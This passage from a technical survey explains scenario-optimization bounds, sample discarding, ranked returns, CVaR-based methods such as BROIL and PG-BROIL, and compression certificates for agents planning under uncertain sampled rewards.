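The formula is easy to use but requires many samples. For a linear program with two variables and ε = β = 0.01, it gives 19,999 samples, and each tenfold reduction in β multiplies that number by ten.

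### From counting subsets to the exact distribution

Calafiore and Campi, in *A new bound on the generalization rate of sampled convex programs*, removed most of this cost by counting subsets. Discarding samples that aren't support constraints, one at a time, eventually leaves d samples that give the same solution as all N. Consider one particular set of d samples, and suppose the solution they determine has a violation probability above ε. It can be the solution for all N samples only if the remaining N−d draws all happen to satisfy it, which has probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^{N-d}$. There are $\binom{N}{d}$ sets to consider, so

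$$\Pr[V>\varepsilon]\ \le\ \binom{N}{d}(1-\varepsilon)^{N-d}.$$

This bound falls exponentially in N, so the required N now grows only with the logarithm of 1/β. The bound is still loose, because it treats every violation probability above ε as if it were only just above ε. A solution that rests on only d draws often has a much larger violation probability, and it is then very unlikely that none of the remaining N−d draws violates it.

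Campi and Garatti found out how much larger. They began with fully supported problems, in which every sample of at least d draws has exactly d support constraints, with probability one. Let F(α) be the probability that the solution from just d draws has a violation probability of at most α. Now take m draws, where m is at least d. The first d of them are the support constraints exactly when the other m−d satisfy the solution that the first d determine. If that solution has violation probability α, this happens with probability $(1-\alpha)^{m-d}$. Any other set of d draws is equally likely to be the support set, and exactly one set is. The probabilities therefore add up to one:

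$$\binom{m}{d}\int_0^1(1-\alpha)^{m-d}\,F(\mathrm{d}\alpha)=1\qquad\text{for every } m\ge d.$$

These equations fix every moment of 1−α, and only one distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 has those moments, namely $F(\alpha)=\alpha^d$. It is the same for every fully supported problem. For N draws, we integrate over the solutions whose violation probability exceeds ε:

$$\Pr[V>\varepsilon]=\binom{N}{d}\int_\varepsilon^1(1-\alpha)^{N-d}\,d\,\alpha^{d-1}\,\mathrm{d}\alpha .$$

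Repeated integration by parts turns this into the sum in the theorem, so the bound holds with equality for fully supported problems. *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) describes the result as a beta distribution and shows that its mean is d/(N+1), so the leave-one-out bound is also exact for these problems.

Other convex problems sometimes have fewer than d support constraints. For these, Campi and Garatti replace the solution with a ball around it and enlarge the ball until it touches the boundaries of d constraints. A ball violates a constraint whenever any part of it does, so its violation probability is at least that of the solution at its centre. The earlier argument applies to the ball and therefore gives an upper bound on the solution's violation probability.

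Repeated draws complicate the two-route example. If the robot draws the harmful hypothesis twice, neither draw is a support constraint, because removing one leaves the other in place. Campi and Garatti handle such coincidences by "heating" the problem. They shift each constraint by a small random amount to separate the copies, apply the result to the shifted problem, and then let the shifts shrink to zero.

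The three bounds require very different numbers of draws. For ε = β = 0.05:

| Free variables d | Average and Markov's inequality | Counting subsets | 2008 theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 399 | 159 | 59 |
| 2 | 799 | 265 | 93 |
| 3 | 1,199 | 373 | 124 |
| 11 | 4,399 | 1,258 | 336 |

The gaps widen for a stricter β. In Campi and Garatti's example with d = 10, β = 10⁻⁵ and ε = 0.05, the theorem requires 581 draws and counting subsets requires 1,344. Markov's inequality would require almost 20 million. In another of their examples, with d = 3, ε = 0.01 and 1,650 draws, counting subsets bounds the failure probability by 48.4, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The theorem gives a bound of about 10⁻⁵.

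### Counting the free variables in a reward problem

In a tabular MDP, which lists every state and action separately, the program has one visit-frequency variable for each pairing of the S states with the A actions. The S balance equations remove S of these SA variables and t adds one, so d is at most S(A−1)+1. For the world with 10,000 states and four actions, this bound is 30,001. With ε = β = 0.05, the theorem requires about 606,000 draws, each of which adds an inequality with up to 40,000 coefficients.

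If the reward is a weighted sum of k features, the achievable expected feature counts form a convex set. We can therefore use the policy's k expected counts as the decision variables, so d is at most k+1. With five features, d = 6 and we need 208 draws, even with 10,000 states. With ten features, d = 11 and we need 336 draws.

d can be lower than k+1. In the two-route example, the features are the probabilities of the two routes. These add up to one, so only one of them is free and d is 2 rather than 3. The same happens if the features indicate terrain types and the agent is always on exactly one type, because the discounted counts then add up to a constant.

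Features with known weights do not count either. Geng and Xie describe a refinement that replaces d with Helly's dimension, the largest number of support constraints the problem can have for any sample. If only r of the k weights are uncertain, each sampled reward only requires the r uncertain features to contribute at least t minus the known part of the return. For given counts of the uncertain features, the agent should choose the policy with the highest known return, which it can find without the samples. That leaves r counts and one required contribution as variables, so there are at most r+1 support constraints. If Alice's robot knew the weights of dirt, grass and the target and were unsure only about lava, 93 draws would be enough, however many other features its reward had.

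Changing the reference point doesn't affect the count, because it only shifts each sample's constraint by a constant. The certificate then applies to relative return, for example by guaranteeing that the policy's regret is at most δ under all but a fraction ε of hypotheses. But the constant for each sample must depend on that sample alone. Rescaling each reward using the mean and spread of all the sampled rewards makes every constraint depend on every draw, so the theorem no longer applies.

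### The cost of ε and β

With d = 2 and ε = β = 0.05, the robot needs 93 draws. Cutting β to 0.005 raises this to 146, but cutting ε to 0.005 instead raises it to 947.

An explicit formula shows why. Campi and colleagues show that it is enough to take

$$N\ \ge\ \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\Big(\ln\frac1\beta+d\Big),$$

and Alamo and colleagues improve this by reducing the factor 2 to e/(e−1), about 1.58, and d to d−1. For d = 11 and ε = β = 0.05, the two formulas give 560 and 412 draws, compared with 336 from the sum itself. A computer can find the smallest N for the sum almost instantly, so the formulas are mainly useful for seeing how N grows. It grows in proportion to 1/ε and roughly in proportion to d, but β appears only inside a logarithm.

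The dependence on ε is hard to avoid for any method that uses only draws from the posterior. If a harmful hypothesis has probability 0.001, a sample of 100 will miss it about nine times out of ten, and a sample that misses it can't show whether the hypothesis has a small probability or zero probability. In Campi and Garatti's figures for d = 10 and β = 10⁻⁵, N rises from 581 at ε = 0.05 to 29,513 at ε = 0.001, about fifty times as many.

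β is cheap because each further draw multiplies the probability of an unrepresentative sample by a factor that is roughly constant once N is large. Campi and colleagues recommend setting it to 10⁻¹⁰ or even 10⁻²⁰, which they regard as zero for practical purposes, and say that N hardly grows. This is a fair description when d is large. With only two free variables, going from 0.05 to 10⁻¹⁰ takes N from 93 to 514, which is still a modest price for such a large change in β. At that level, Calafiore suggests, a designer should worry about the other assumptions in the model first. For sampled rewards, the first thing to check would be the posterior.

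### Why 93 draws are too many for the two-route robot

The robot's certificate for ε = 0.05 fails only if every draw is harmless, because V is then 0.1. The probability of this is 0.9⁵, or 0.59, with five draws and 0.047 with 29. Although 29 draws are enough to bring the failure probability below β = 0.05, the theorem requires 93. Its bound on the failure probability for 29 draws is 0.57, about twelve times the true value.

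There are two reasons for the gap. The theorem has to hold for every posterior, including one in which the harmful hypothesis has a probability only just above 0.05. Drawing that hypothesis at least once with 95% confidence would take 59 draws instead of 29. The rest of the gap comes from the number of support constraints. The theorem allows for two when d = 2, but in this example a single harmful draw settles the matter, so Helly's dimension is 1. (The refined theorem formally excludes problems in which repeated draws leave no support constraint, as they do here, but the direct calculation also gives 59.)

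With a different posterior, the robot would need almost all of the 93 draws. If the values of both routes are uncertain, independent and continuously distributed over the same range, the sampled reward that is worst for one route is usually not the worst for the other. The best policy is then a mixture that gives equal returns under two of the sampled rewards. Removing either reward would change the mixture, so the problem usually has two support constraints and the bound is nearly exact. Someone who can only draw from the posterior doesn't know in advance which kind of problem they have.

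The bound can be much looser than this. Calafiore and Campi used 5,170 draws to design a controller for an uncertain system with six variables, setting ε = 0.01 and β = 0.001. When they tested it on six million new draws, the violation probability was about 0.00001, almost 900 times smaller than the certified bound.

Pushing the violation probability far below ε can lower the return. Geng and Xie note that with a very large N, the solution satisfies almost every possible constraint and becomes overly conservative. For example, at ε = 0.2 the percentile criterion selects the short route, with a return level of 10. The theorem requires 22 draws for this ε and β = 0.05. With probability 0.90, at least one draw is the harmful hypothesis, and the robot then takes the detour, with a return of 6.

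## Less cautious alternatives: discarding samples, ranking them, and averaging the tail

The sampled worst-case program finds a policy that probably satisfies the chance constraint, but other policies may satisfy it with a much higher return level. With 93 draws, the two-route robot takes the detour with probability above 0.9999, even at ε = 0.2, where the short route would reach a level of 10 and the detour reaches 6.

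Drawing more samples doesn't help, because each one can only lower the highest achievable minimum. As N grows, t falls towards the worst case over all hypotheses. A Gaussian posterior has no worst case, so a policy's lowest sampled return keeps falling, though slowly. The lowest of 100 returns is on average about 2.5 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of a million is about 4.9 below. By comparison, the return that the policy has an 80% chance of reaching is only 0.84 standard deviations below the mean.

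Using fewer draws doesn't solve the problem either, because the violation probability V then varies too much from sample to sample. For a policy fixed in advance, ε = 0.2 and β = 0.05 require 14 draws, and V then averages 0.067, a third of the tolerance ε. With four draws, V averages 0.2 but exceeds that in 41% of samples.

### Sampling and discarding

A better approach is to draw many rewards and ignore some of the worst. Campi and Garatti (2010), in *A Sampling-and-Discarding Approach to Chance-Constrained Optimization*, remove r of the N sampled constraints and optimize over the rest. They prove that

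$$\Pr[V>\varepsilon]\ \le\ \binom{r+d-1}{r}\sum_{i=0}^{r+d-1}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}.$$

Calafiore (2010), in *Random Convex Programs*, independently derived essentially the same bound. With r = 0, the bound reduces to the 2008 theorem. Each removal adds a term to the sum and increases the binomial coefficient in front. The draws to remove can be chosen by any rule, including one that depends on the solution, provided only that the final policy falls short of t under every removed reward.

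The proof extends the argument for r = 0. In a fully supported problem, the solution determined by d draws has violation probability α with density $d\alpha^{d-1}$. Given α, it violates r particular draws and satisfies the other N−d−r with probability $\alpha^r(1-\alpha)^{N-d-r}$. Summing over all choices of the d draws and the r draws gives

$$\binom{N}{d}\binom{N-d}{r}\int_\varepsilon^1 \alpha^r(1-\alpha)^{N-d-r}\,d\,\alpha^{d-1}\,\mathrm{d}\alpha ,$$

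which equals the bound above. At ε = 0 only the binomial coefficient remains, so the coefficient is the average number of solutions that rest on d draws and violate exactly r others. The removal rule selects one of these solutions after seeing the sample, and the bound has to cover the possibility that it selects a bad one.

Suppose the two-route robot draws 200 hypotheses, with ε = 0.2 and β = 0.05. For d = 2 the bound allows 23 removals. On average 20 of the draws are harmful, and in about 80% of samples there are no more than 23. The robot can then remove all of them and take the short route, with t = 10. With 500 draws it can remove about 70, which is almost always enough, since only about 50 are harmful. More draws now bring the robot closer to the optimum. At ε = 0.05 the same 500 draws allow only about a dozen removals, so the robot stays on the road, as it should. (Formally, the theorems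 exclude posteriors that can produce the same hypothesis twice. Adding a tiny random amount to each sampled return separates the copies.)

The bound holds for any removal rule, but the gain in return depends heavily on the rule. Trying every way to remove 23 of 200 draws would mean solving about 10³⁰ programs. Calafiore describes two faster methods. The greedy method removes the support constraint whose removal improves the solution most, solves the program again and repeats. This typically means solving about rd+1 programs. The other method removes the draw with the largest Lagrange multiplier each time, and requires solving r+1 programs. The multiplier measures how much the optimum would improve if that draw's constraint were slightly relaxed.

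Greedy removal can fail on the two-route problem. While at least two harmful draws remain, removing one gains almost nothing, so no single removal looks worthwhile. Finding the best set of removals means solving the percentile criterion on the sample itself, with ε replaced by r/N. This requires choosing which hypotheses to give up, the hard problem that sampling was supposed to avoid.

Anyone who can solve that problem can get as close to the true percentile optimum as they like. Calafiore proves that for any ε₁ below ε, some choice of N and r almost certainly puts t between the best levels at ε₁ and at ε. For problems with at most five support constraints, optimally removing 595 of 8,133 draws puts t between the best levels for ε₁ = 0.06 and ε = 0.1, with confidence 1−10⁻⁶. Larger samples also allow a larger share of draws to be removed. At ε = 0.1 and β = 10⁻⁹, such a problem allows 32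 removals from 1,000 draws, or 3.2%, and 3,426 from 40,000, or 8.6%.

Users don't have to fix r in advance if they pay for each value they consider. Campi and Garatti illustrate this by fitting a cubic curve to 2,000 data points and surrounding it with the narrowest strip that contains them all. They then remove points greedily, ten at a time. The table shows some of the results:

| Points removed | Width of the strip | Bound on the probability that a new point falls outside |
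|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.08 | 0.017 |
| 10 | 4.32 | 0.031 |
| 50 | 2.84 | 0.068 |
| 90 | 2.06 | 0.097 |

Each of the ten bounds fails with probability at most 10⁻¹⁰, so all of them hold together with confidence 1−10⁻⁹. The user can therefore look at the whole list before choosing a strip. An agent's owner could weigh return levels against violation probabilities in the same way.

Romao, Papachristodoulou and Margellos (2020), in *On the exact feasibility of convex scenario programs with discarded constraints*, get rid of the binomial coefficient by restricting how the draws are removed. They solve the program, remove all d support constraints at once, and repeat. If there are fewer than d support constraints, they fill up the batch with other draws in an order fixed beforehand. The bound is then

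$$\Pr[V>\varepsilon]\ \le\ \sum_{i=0}^{r+d-1}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i},$$

where r must be a multiple of d. Some problems attain it exactly, so no better bound exists for this scheme in general. The final solution also no longer has to violate every removed constraint.

In a test on a production problem with ten variables and 2,000 scenarios, the extra removals improved the objective by about 4% over the older bound at ε = 0.08. At ε = 0.03 and below there was no improvement, because the scheme can only remove complete batches of ten scenarios. The scheme is also much faster than greedy removal, since removing 100 scenarios required solving 11 programs instead of 1,101.

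Romao and colleagues warn that the gain depends on the problem, and for the two-route robot the scheme is worse. With 200 draws it allows 28 removals instead of 23, but each batch of two typically removes one harmful draw and one harmless draw. The 14 batches therefore eliminate about 15 harmful draws, and a typical sample has 20. The older bound is looser, but it lets the robot choose all 23 removals.

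Choosing draws at random also limits how much selection weakens the guarantee. Cannon (2017) proposes a randomized strategy and shows that its confidence bounds are tighter than those for greedy or optimal removal.

### Ranking the sampled returns

Discarding samples changes the policy, but one can also keep the worst-case policy and learn more about it from the same draws. The policy has a return under each of the N sampled rewards, and the basic certificate uses only the lowest, t. If the other returns are far above t, then t probably describes the policy very pessimistically.

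Carè, Garatti and Campi, in *Randomized min-max optimization*, make this precise. Sort the policy's sampled returns from lowest to highest and let $t_{(k)}$ be the k-th. When the program has d support constraints, the d lowest returns all equal t. For each k from d to N, let $\rho_k$ be the probability that a new reward gives the policy less than $t_{(k)}$. These probabilities are unknown, but their joint distribution is the same for every posterior. It is the distribution of the d-th to N-th smallest of N independent random numbers spread uniformly between 0 and 1, which statisticians call an ordered Dirichlet distribution. Each $\rho_k$ therefore satisfies

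$$\Pr[\rho_k>\varepsilon]=\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i},\qquad \mathbb{E}[\rho_k]=\frac{k}{N+1}.$$

The result assumes that a policy's return equals any given value with probability zero. Without that assumption, the sum is still an upper bound on the probability that $\rho_k$ exceeds ε.

For a policy fixed in advance, the same formula is elementary and holds from k = 1. Carè and colleagues show that optimizing the policy on the same draws makes only the d−1 lowest ranks unusable. Returns from rank d onwards are as informative as they would be for a policy fixed in advance.

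Suppose an agent with five features, so that d = 6, solves the program with 1,000 draws. With 95% confidence, the probability that a new reward gives the policy less than its 179th lowest sampled return is at most 0.2. That return can be much higher than t, and certifying it takes no further draws, as Carè, Garatti and Campi (2015) emphasize in *Scenario min-max optimization and the risk of empirical costs*. The rank must be fixed in advance. Choosing it after looking at the returns requires bounds that hold for all ranks at once, which can be derived from the joint distribution.

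Carè and colleagues demonstrate this on a regression with ten coefficients and 3,000 data points. The largest error in the sample was 5.55, and the probability that a new error exceeds it is at most 1.09%. The probability is at most 4% for an error above 4 and at most 10% for an error above 3.01. All the bounds hold together with confidence 0.9997. The figure of 5.55 alone would give a rather poor idea of how well the regression usually does.

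Ranking doesn't help the two-route robot. The worst-case program has already rejected the short route and chosen the detour, which returns 6 under every hypothesis, so every rank has the same level. Ranking the detour's returns can't show that the short route would have returned 10 under 90% of the posterior. Discarding differs mainly in that it can find a different policy, which makes up for the binomial coefficient in its bound.

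### Conditional value at risk

CVaR, the average return over the worst fraction ε of hypotheses, accounts for how large the losses in that fraction are, which the percentile criterion does not. If a hypothesis straddles the boundary of the fraction, the average includes only enough of its probability to bring the total to ε.

At ε = 0.2, the worst fifth of the distribution for the short route is made up equally of the harmful hypothesis, which has probability 0.1, and part of the harmless one. The CVaR is therefore (−20+10)/2 = −5. A robot that takes the short route with probability p has a CVaR of 6−11p, so maximizing CVaR means taking the detour, whereas the percentile criterion favors the short route. If the loss were 200 instead of 20, the CVaR of the short route would fall to −95.

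CVaR never exceeds the percentile level, because it averages returns at or below that level. A policy with a CVaR of c therefore returns at least c under all but a fraction ε of the hypotheses, which makes CVaR a safe substitute for the percentile. But it can be very cautious. For the two-route robot, the percentile criterion switches to the short route at ε = 0.1, while CVaR switches only at ε = 0.75. CVaR is still less cautious than the worst case over a large sample, and it doesn't drift downwards as N grows.

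It is also much easier to optimize than the percentile. For a policy π,

$$\text{CVaR}_\varepsilon(\pi)=\max_{\sigma}\Big(\sigma-\frac1\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[\max(0,\ \sigma-\text{return}(\pi,R))\big]\Big).$$

The expectation is the average shortfall below a threshold σ, and the best σ is the percentile level. For the short route, σ = 10 gives 10 − 5 × 0.1 × 30 = −5, as before. The expression in brackets is concave in σ and the visit frequencies together, so a local improvement method can't get stuck at an inferior policy. In the earlier example with three equally likely hypotheses and ε = 1/3, policies A and B both reached a percentile level of 1, but their even mixture did not. A and B each have a CVaR of −1, while the mixture has a CVaR of 0, so mixing improves the CVaR.

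### BROIL

Brown and colleagues turned this into a planning method for uncertain rewards, called Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning, or BROIL. It maximizes a weighted average of the posterior mean and CVaR over N draws from the posterior:

$$\begin{aligned}\max_{x\ge0,\;z\ge0,\;\sigma}\quad&\lambda\,\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\psi_i(x)+(1-\lambda)\Big(\sigma-\frac{1}{\varepsilon N}\sum_{i=1}^N z_i\Big)\\ \text{subject to}\quad& z_i\ \ge\ \sigma-\psi_i(x)\qquad(i=1,\dots,N),\end{aligned}$$

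together with the balance equations for the visit frequencies x. Here $\psi_i(x)$ is the policy's performance under sampled reward i, and $z_i$ is its shortfall below σ. This is still a linear program. A weight of λ = 1 maximizes the average return, and λ = 0 maximizes CVaR alone. If λ = 0 and ε = 1/N, the worst fraction is a single draw and BROIL reduces to the sampled worst-case program.

Brown and colleagues let the user choose λ because they think the right amount of caution depends on the task. For the two-route robot at ε = 0.2, the objective is 6+(12λ−11)p, so the robot takes the short route only if λ is above 11/12.

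Performance can mean either a policy's return or that return minus the demonstrator's. The second is called baseline regret. Because the demonstrator's policy is unknown, baseline regret in practice uses the average feature counts of the demonstrations instead.

Their first experiment used no demonstrations. A factory must decide whether to replace a machine's parts at each of four stages of the machine's life. Doing nothing is cheap on average but has a small chance of a very high cost, and this chance grows as the machine ages. The planner used 2,000 sampled cost functions and ε = 0.01. With λ = 1 it never replaced the parts. With λ = 0 it always replaced them in the last stage and sometimes in the second and third. With intermediate values of λ, CVaR was much better and average return only slightly lower.

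The second experiment was the gridworld with red and white cells described earlier. Besides the two versions of BROIL, it included three other approaches:

- The worst-case method was the linear program of Syed and colleagues, adapted to allow negative weights. It avoided red cells but tried to match the demonstrator's feature counts exactly, and its very random policy did not always reach the exit quickly.
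- Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which also matches feature counts but ignores risk, sometimes crossed red cells and sometimes moved away from the exit.
- Optimizing the mean reward led straight through the red cells.

At higher λ, the regret version of BROIL took the shortcut too. Brown and colleagues report that it beat the worst-case and maximum entropy methods on both average performance and CVaR. But they measured both over the posterior, without committing to a true reward function, and BROIL maximizes these same quantities. With exact optimization over the same draws, no other method could have done better on both, so the comparison shows only how large the differences are. The worst-case method also guarded against every weight vector of bounded size, including ones that contradict the demonstration, so the experiment doesn't test BROIL against the worst of N posterior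 samples.

The linear program is practical for medium-sized problems. Solving a grid with 3,600 states took about two minutes on a laptop, not counting the time to sample the rewards.

### A policy-gradient version

BROIL's linear program requires a finite list of states and actions and known transition probabilities. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, remove both requirements. Their method, PG-BROIL, trains a parameterized policy by repeating four steps:

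1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
2. Score every trajectory under all N sampled rewards and estimate the policy's return under each.
3. Find σ by trying each of the N estimated returns, since the best value is always one of them.
4. Update the policy, giving each sampled reward a weight proportional to λ, plus (1−λ)/ε if the policy's return under that reward is at most σ.

The update therefore concentrates on the rewards under which the policy currently does worst. Using more sampled rewards takes more computation but no extra interaction with the environment.

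In one test, a robot could reach its goal faster by crossing a grey area whose value was uncertain. Crossing was worth 5 on average but had a 5% chance of a loss of 500. The robot cut straight across at high λ and went around at low λ. But at λ = 0, training became unstable, and the policy had a lower average return and a lower CVaR than the policy for λ = 0.2. Javed and colleagues suspect the instability came from the abrupt change in the weights when a return crosses σ. A smoother risk measure gave similar results, which counts somewhat against that explanation.

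PG-BROIL also trained agents from small numbers of preferences between demonstrations. In the task TrashBot, a robot had to learn from three comparisons to collect trash and stay out of a grey border. PG-BROIL collected 8.4 pieces per episode. An agent that optimized the mean reward of the same kind of posterior collected 1.6, and the best of the other methods, direct imitation, collected 3.4. Under the mean reward, standing in the white area was worth about as much as collecting trash, so that agent had little reason to pick anything up. Many sampled rewards gave the white area a negative value, and PG-BROIL had to do well under those too.

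A robot arm learned from five comparisons, none of which showed what happens in a certain region of the table. In new layouts, the mean-optimizing agent spent 13.5 steps per episode in that region, while PG-BROIL spent 1.7. PG-BROIL also spent slightly more time at the target (102.0 steps against 94.5), though both figures varied a lot between episodes. In the Atari game Boxing, PG-BROIL scored 23.9 points, and the other methods scored at most 1.7.

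These are large gains, but for TrashBot and Boxing the researchers report only the best value of λ, which favours their method. For TrashBot, that value was 0.8, which put most of the weight on the mean. None of the comparisons includes an agent that maximizes its worst return over the sampled rewards, so they show that some caution helps, but not that CVaR is the best form of it.

### The guarantee for a sampled CVaR

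The scenario theorem doesn't cover BROIL. In the worst-case program, at most d draws can affect the result, however large N is. With λ = 0, 2,000 draws and ε = 0.05, BROIL's objective averages the 100 lowest returns, so removing any one of those draws can change the result. The theorem's bound is useless here because BROIL's linear program has a shortfall variable $z_i$ for every draw, which makes d larger than N.

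Brown and colleagues describe their objective as a sample average approximation, a standard technique with known error bounds for finite samples, but do not derive a bound for BROIL. A simple one follows from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far the fraction of sampled returns below a level can differ from the true probability, for all levels at once. If a policy fixed in advance has returns between a and b, then with probability at least 1−β, for β up to one half,

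$$\text{true CVaR}\ \ge\ \text{sampled CVaR}-\frac{b-a}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}.$$

For the short route, b−a is 30. At ε = 0.2 and β = 0.05, the margin is about 4.1 with 2,000 draws, and reducing it to 1 takes about 34,000 draws. An optimized policy needs a larger margin because the optimizer favours policies that happen to score well on the sample.

Subtracting a valid margin from the sampled CVaR gives a level that the policy reaches under all but a fraction ε of the hypotheses. But this bound requires known limits on the returns, which are unbounded under a Gaussian posterior, and its margin shrinks only as 1/√N. The bound also assumes independent draws. The posterior sampler in the gridworld experiment produced correlated ones, so Brown and colleagues kept only every fifth draw to reduce the correlation.

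## Certificates computed after the policy has been found

In the 2008 theorem, the number of draws grows with the number of free decision variables. A neural policy with a billion weights would require about 20 billion sampled rewards at ε = 0.05. Even that many draws would not give a certificate, because the theorem also assumes convexity, and a nonconvex problem can have more support constraints than variables.

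For example, suppose an agent has to commit to one of 100 routes, so its only decision variable is the route number. There are 99 sampled reward functions. Under the i-th, route i is worth −20, the other routes from 1 to 99 are worth 6, and route 100 is worth 5. The agent takes route 100, which has the best worst case. All 99 sampled rewards are support constraints, because removing the i-th would make route i the best choice.

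We can get a certificate that doesn't depend on the size of the policy either by solving the program and then counting how many draws determine the solution, or by testing the finished policy on new draws.

### Counting the draws behind a solution

A support list is a subset of the sampled rewards that gives the same policy and the same t as the full sample, and in which no reward can be removed without changing the policy or t. The complexity of a solution is the size of its smallest support list. If the two-route robot draws the harmful hypothesis three times, none of the three draws is a support constraint, but each is a support list on its own, so the complexity is 1.

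One can find a support list by removing each draw in turn and solving the program again. If the solution stays the same, the draw stays out. In a convex problem, only the draws under which the policy returns exactly t need checking.

Garatti and Campi (2019), in *Risk and complexity in scenario optimization*, showed that the complexity k says a great deal about the violation probability V, whatever the posterior. In its one-sided form, their result is that V ≤ ε(k) with probability at least 1−β, where ε(k) is the solution between 0 and 1 of

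$$\binom{N}{k}(1-\varepsilon)^{N-k}=\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{m=k}^{N-1}\binom{m}{k}(1-\varepsilon)^{m-k}\qquad(k<N),$$

and ε(N) = 1. The left side is the bound that Calafiore and Campi obtained by counting subsets, with k in place of d. A computer solves the equation instantly. For N = 1,000 it gives these limits on V:

| Complexity k | k/N | ε(k) for β = 0.05 | ε(k) for β = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
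| 1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.9% | 2.2% |
| 6 | 0.6% | 1.6% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 1% | 2.2% | 3.8% |
| 50 | 5% | 7.3% | 9.8% |
| 100 | 10% | 13.2% | 16.1% |

This can save many draws. For the world with 10,000 states and four actions, the theorem required about 606,000 draws to certify 5%. If we draw 1,000 rewards instead and find that the solution rests on only ten of them, the certificate is 2.2%. But the solution could also rest on several hundred, and then the certificate would be nearly worthless.

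When d is small, counting can make the certificate worse, because the bound then has to hold for every value of k at once. With five features, d = 6, and the 2008 theorem gives a limit of about 1.05% from 1,000 draws without any counting. The limit in the table is lower than that only if the complexity is 1 or 2.

In *On the consistency of the risk evaluation in the scenario approach*, Garatti and Campi prove that the gap between ε(k) and k/N shrinks to zero as N grows, at worst at a rate of about ln(N)/√N. Their two-sided version also bounds V from below. A policy that depends on 100 of 1,000 draws therefore has a violation probability of roughly 10%. A user who wants a less cautious policy can see how much of the tolerance is unused.

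The lower bound assumes non-degeneracy, which means that simultaneously removing all the draws that aren't support constraints doesn't change the solution. The example of the robot with three harmful draws violates this assumption, because none of the three is a support constraint, yet removing all of them would send the robot across the terrain.

### Dropping convexity and non-degeneracy

Non-degeneracy fails routinely in non-convex problems, whereas in convex problems it usually fails only through coincidences such as repeated draws. Suppose the robot must choose a single route, and the loss on harmful terrain varies continuously, so no two draws are the same. The robot takes the detour if any draw puts the short route below 6. If exactly two draws do so, neither is a support constraint, because removing just one would not change the robot's choice, although removing both would.

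*Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems* (2019) lists this as one of three reasons why researchers long considered the scenario approach inapplicable to non-convex problems. The others were that there was no useful bound on the number of support constraints and that nobody could reliably find the optimum. A 2018 theory avoided all three problems by certifying any feasible solution, optimal or not, after it had been found.

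Its bound, which comes from setting $\binom{N}{k}(1-\varepsilon)^{N-k}$ equal to β/N for each k, is loose. With 1,000 draws and β = 0.05, it certifies 6.2% at k = 10 and 31% at k = 100, compared with 2.2% and 13.2% in the table. Garatti and Campi show that the bound doesn't converge to k/N as the number of draws grows.

In *Compression, Generalization and Learning* (2023), Campi and Garatti proved that the sharper ε(k) also holds without non-degeneracy. Their proof used an optimization over infinitely many variables. In *Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight* (2026), Paccagnan and Tirlea found a proof that only involves counting.

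Let a fixed rule pick one support list when several are equally small. Let $p_{k,m}$ be the probability that, after m draws, this list consists of exactly the first k draws and V exceeds ε(k). One more draw can leave the list in place only if the policy reaches t under it, which has probability below 1−ε(k). Hence $p_{k,m+1}\le(1-\varepsilon(k))\,p_{k,m}$, and repeating this gives

$$p_{k,N}\ \le\ (1-\varepsilon(k))^{N-m}\,p_{k,m}.$$

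Any other k of the m draws are equally likely to form the list, so $\sum_k\binom{m}{k}p_{k,m}$ is the probability of a bad solution after m draws, which is at most one. Now divide the equation for ε(k) by $(1-\varepsilon(k))^{N-k}$, multiply it by $p_{k,N}$ and apply the inequality above. Summing over k gives

$$\Pr[\text{the certificate is wrong}]=\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\binom{N}{k}p_{k,N}\ \le\ \frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{m=0}^{N-1}\sum_{k=0}^{m}\binom{m}{k}p_{k,m}\ \le\ \beta .$$

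The proof does not use the dimension of the policy or the shape of the feasible set. Paccagnan and Tirlea construct examples in which the certificate is wrong with probability arbitrarily close to β, so any improvement would need further assumptions.

Any support list gives a valid certificate, because ε(k) increases with k, but *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (2026) notes that finding one can be computationally hard in non-convex problems. Each check of a candidate list requires solving the problem again and getting exactly the same answer. Since k is also unknown before solving, the number of draws needed can't be known in advance. When the complexity has a known limit, *Improved Compression Bounds for Scenario Decision Making* (2025) gives bounds based on that limit, which also don't require non-degeneracy.

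### Three conditions on the decision rule

The theorem applies to any rule that turns a sample of rewards into a decision, here a policy and a level t, as long as the rule meets three conditions that Garatti and Campi set out:

1. The order of the draws doesn't matter.
2. Adding draws under which the policy already reaches t leaves the decision unchanged.
3. Adding a draw under which the policy falls short of t changes the decision.

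Exact worst-case optimization meets all three, with or without convexity. If the best policy for the old sample also reaches t under the new rewards, it is still the best, because adding constraints can't make a better policy available. If it falls below t under any of them, the old pair of policy and t is no longer allowed.

Gradient training can break the first condition, because stochastic gradient descent processes the data in batches and a different order usually gives different weights. The third is easy to meet if t is always the lowest return in the sample, because adding a reward function that gives the policy a return below t then forces either the policy or t to change.

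Gradient training fails the second condition. Suppose a policy has a single weight p, which starts at 0.4, and its return under the one sampled reward is p. Two gradient steps of size 0.1 bring p to 0.6, so t = 0.6. Suppose we then add a reward under which the return is 3p − 1. At p = 0.6 that return is 0.8, so the policy already satisfies the new reward. But at the starting weight of 0.4 it is only 0.2, the lower of the two returns. If we train again from the start on both rewards, always improving the lower return, the first step follows the steeper slope to p = 0.7 and the second ends at 0.8 instead of 0.6, even though the policy already satisfied the added reward.

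If p were limited to at most 1, both runs would reach p = 1 after enough steps, and the difference would disappear. With a neural network, however, two runs that differ in one early step generally end at different weights, even if the policies are equally good. When training maximizes an average over the sampled rewards, every reward affects every step, whether or not the policy already satisfies it. Reproducing the trained weights exactly would then require the entire sample, so k = N and ε(N) = 1, which makes the certificate vacuous.

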